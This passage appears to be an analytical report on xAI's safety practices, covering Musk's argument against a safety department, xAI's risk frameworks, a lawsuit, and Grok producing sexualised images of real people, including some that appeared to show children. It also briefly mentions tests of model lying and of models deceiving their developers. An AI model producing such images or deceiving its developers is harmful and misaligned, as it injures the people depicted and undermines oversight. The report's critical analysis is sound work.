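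Two employees who had recently left xAI spoke anonymously to The Verge for Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026). Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* quotes one as calling safety "a dead org" and the other as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". "Zero" was an exaggeration, since the first source said that basic filters remained for material such as child sexual abuse images.

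The first source also blamed Grok's turn towards sexual content partly on the company letting the safety team go. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI had embraced sexual content by the summer of 2025, months before the three leaders left. The loss of safety staff may therefore have made the problem worse, but it can't have started it.

### Musk's argument

Musk was replying to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had posted extracts from Field's article and who reprints the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk wrote that safety was everyone's job and "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket.

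He has a point that safety departments can lack power. OpenAI's executives refused Superalignment's requests for chips, and NASA's safety staff went along with the managers before Columbia broke up. A weak department can even do harm if executives use it to reassure reporters and if engineers come to think of safety as somebody else's problem. A company that really held every engineer responsible for the harm their work could do might be safer than one with a weak safety department.

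But a company can give a powerless safety department authority, as the Columbia investigators recommended. Closing it leaves the company with fewer people who understand safety and gives nobody else the authority the department lacked. Musk did not say who at xAI could stop a release.

Mowshowitz agreed that everyone should take responsibility for safety. He compared it to security, recruiting and cost control, which are also everyone's job in a sense, though companies still hire specialists for them. He wondered whether Musk was describing xAI's former safety department. If so, Musk was dismissing the people who, by Mowshowitz's account, had done all of xAI's public-facing safety work.

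### Tesla and SpaceX

Musk's two examples, Tesla and SpaceX, are wrong as he stated them. Mowshowitz noted that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has flight safety and mission assurance teams. The Tesla team is a weak counterexample, because such teams mainly protect workers and the area around factories, while Musk was talking about cars. SpaceX's teams are much closer to what he said the company lacks.

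The licensing rules that the Federal Aviation Administration issued in 2020 call for such a role. They require a launch operator to appoint a safety official with direct access to the mission director. The official can examine all of the operator's ground and flight safety work and independently monitors whether staff follow the rules. The mission director must make sure the official's concerns are addressed. The trust that Musk cites also came after NASA, an outside customer, had checked SpaceX's work for years. NASA reviewed the company's Dragon capsule before certifying it in 2020 for regular flights with astronauts.

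Tesla has more freedom before a sale because American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can then investigate defects and order recalls. In December 2023, after an investigation by the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars to change their Autopilot driver-assistance software.

Engineers at either company work to standards that outsiders wrote, and they know that outsiders may inspect the results. This makes it much easier to rely on ordinary staff for safety. Grok needs no comparable licence before its release in the United States, so xAI would have to set and enforce more of its safety standards itself.

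SpaceX's safety record with its workers is also less reassuring than its record with astronauts. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries at the company, including amputations and one death, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its staff extensively. The injuries are a reason to doubt that everyone there treats safety as their job, though they don't show that the company's rockets are unsafe.

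The comparison is also weak because rocket engineers know what a rocket is for, while people use AI models for so many purposes that a developer can't anticipate them all. xAI (2025) made this point about AI in its own Risk Management Framework six months before Musk's post, writing that AI presents "unique challenges as compared to standard risk management practices" in fields such as aerospace engineering.

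### What xAI has published

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The framework followed on 20 August. AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, noted that the company published its first model card, the equivalent of OpenAI's system cards, at about the same time.

The August framework sets two numerical limits, more than many safety policies do. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test developed with the nonprofit SecureBio. Its rate of lying also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

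Neither limit is demanding. A model could pass while answering 4% of restricted questions and lying in 49% of the MASK cases. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kinds of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, so even a strict limit on MASK would have revealed little about that danger.

At the end of December, xAI (2025) stated in a revised framework that it complied with California's new transparency law. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 covers process more thoroughly (xAI, 2026). In it, xAI requires risk evaluations before releasing a model to the public, promises a full assessment of frontier models at least once a year, and uses terms from the European code of practice.

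The frameworks are vaguer about who does the work. Both the August 2025 and June 2026 versions say that xAI designates "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. That is a sensible way to run embedded safety work, but a title alone doesn't show how many owners there are, how senior they are or how much time they have for it. In its section on accepting risk, the 2026 version gives the decision to "xAI" and names no post or committee.

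Musk gave no figure for staff time either. Suppose a rival has a safety team of 30, and xAI has three specialists and 1,000 other engineers. To match the rival's hours, each of those engineers would have to spend about 65 minutes a week on safety. An outsider couldn't rule that out from a staff list. But Field's second source said engineers pushed changes straight into the live product, and for a long time no human reviewed them. That is hard to reconcile with each engineer doing an hour of careful safety work a week.

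### The image scandal

The frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and on loss of control over AI. xAI got into the most trouble over a different kind of harm, which was a better test of Musk's claim than any document could be.

After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk pressed xAI to make Grok more popular and promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", according to Siddiqui and colleagues. xAI originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer, one person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them.

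Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June, a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views. In December, xAI built its image editor into X anyway, so anyone with an account could use it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The centre sampled images at random, found 101 sexualised images of children and scaled the result up, according to an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, so the total includes some fairly mild pictures. Musk, who had sued the centre in 2023, said he was not aware of any "naked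 underage images" from Grok. Because the centre's definition was broad, his statement and its estimate could both be true.

xAI lacked someone responsible for acting on the warnings. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety staff found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. If safety had been everyone's job, they could have contacted almost any team. The staff who trained Grok also had a boss who wanted users to stay longer, and refusing requests works against that.

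Musk could fairly reply that X had dedicated safety teams and they didn't prevent the scandal either. Their warnings had no effect, which supports his view that a department without power exists only for show. But this doesn't support his alternative, because the engineers he relied on built and released the feature.

After the outcry began, the company restricted image generation to paying users. On 14 January 2026 it announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make such images in the separate Grok app. By then regulators in California, Britain and the European Union had opened investigations.

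### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who says he built systems used to train Grok, alleges that he was fired for treating safety as part of his job. He joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position. In a lawsuit filed in California in June 2026, he claims that he repeatedly complained that the company neglected safety, and that Ba rejected the safeguards he wanted. He says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

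These are allegations, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, as Claims Journal noted. Kim had just become president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as a financial one in the case. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he repeated his account to the New York City Council in October, adding that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. A SpaceX government-relations manager testified that she did not know about the firing, but the council's speaker told reporters that she did not believe the manager.

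Kim says in his complaint that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba flouted his instructions. If he is right, even the owner's instructions were not enough without someone with the authority to check that managers followed them. Ba led both research and safety, so by this account Kim was taking his objections to the man responsible for getting the model built.

xAI's August 2025 framework promised employees an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, with protection from retaliation. By Kim's account, he lost his job the following month. The lawsuit may show whether he could have used that channel, and whether anyone outside Ba's reporting line would have heard him.

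### Since the merger

xAI began recruiting for its safety team after the image scandal, Siddiqui and colleagues reported. One advertisement sought an engineer to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to children, and another a manager to deal with law enforcement. These are useful jobs, but they involve policing a product already in use, and advertisements don't show how many people the company hired. Neither xAI nor SpaceX has published a headcount that would settle it.

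The company is evidently doing some safety work. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that SpaceX added new safeguards when it launched the model in September 2026, and said the model had set records on two tests of how well models block dangerous requests in biology and hacking. Those results are better evidence for Musk's claim than his remarks about cars. But they concern refusals, which engineers can improve close to a launch, so they give little evidence about whether anyone at the company studies how a future model might deceive its developers.

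The company still faces legal action over its older failures. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, as MadRobot reported in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the companies ignored years of warnings, some from staff. No court has yet tested those claims.

The AI business is now called SpaceXAI, and Musk says it will be renamed SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026). Under the White House accord, SpaceX also has to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, as Stan reported on 6 December. By 6 December, no public report had confirmed that its internal safety team existed. Musk's company has thus promised to create something close to what he called fake in February, and whether the team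 is fake will depend on who can overrule it.

### How the claim differs from OpenAI's

OpenAI says that specialists who used to work in one team now do the same work in others. An outsider can try to check that by tracking where they work, reading what they publish and asking who manages them. xAI's best-known safety staff left the company, so there is hardly anyone to track. Musk's claim is about the habits of engineers who were never safety specialists, and he offered no evidence for it.

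The two companies also face different criticisms. At OpenAI, the main problem is that embedding can make it hard to measure how much safety effort remains. xAI had so few dedicated safety staff that spreading the work across teams hid little, and Musk openly defended having no safety department. His post is an excuse in the sense used here, a bad argument that few specialists are enough. The argument would be better if SpaceX named the people responsible for its risks, gave them protected time and let one of them hold back a release that Musk wanted.

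OpenAI has already done part of this. It has named the head of safety its subject leaders report to, its board committee can halt a release, and in August 2026 it slowed a model because of its own test findings. xAI's clearest public retreat came in January 2026, after millions of the images had spread.
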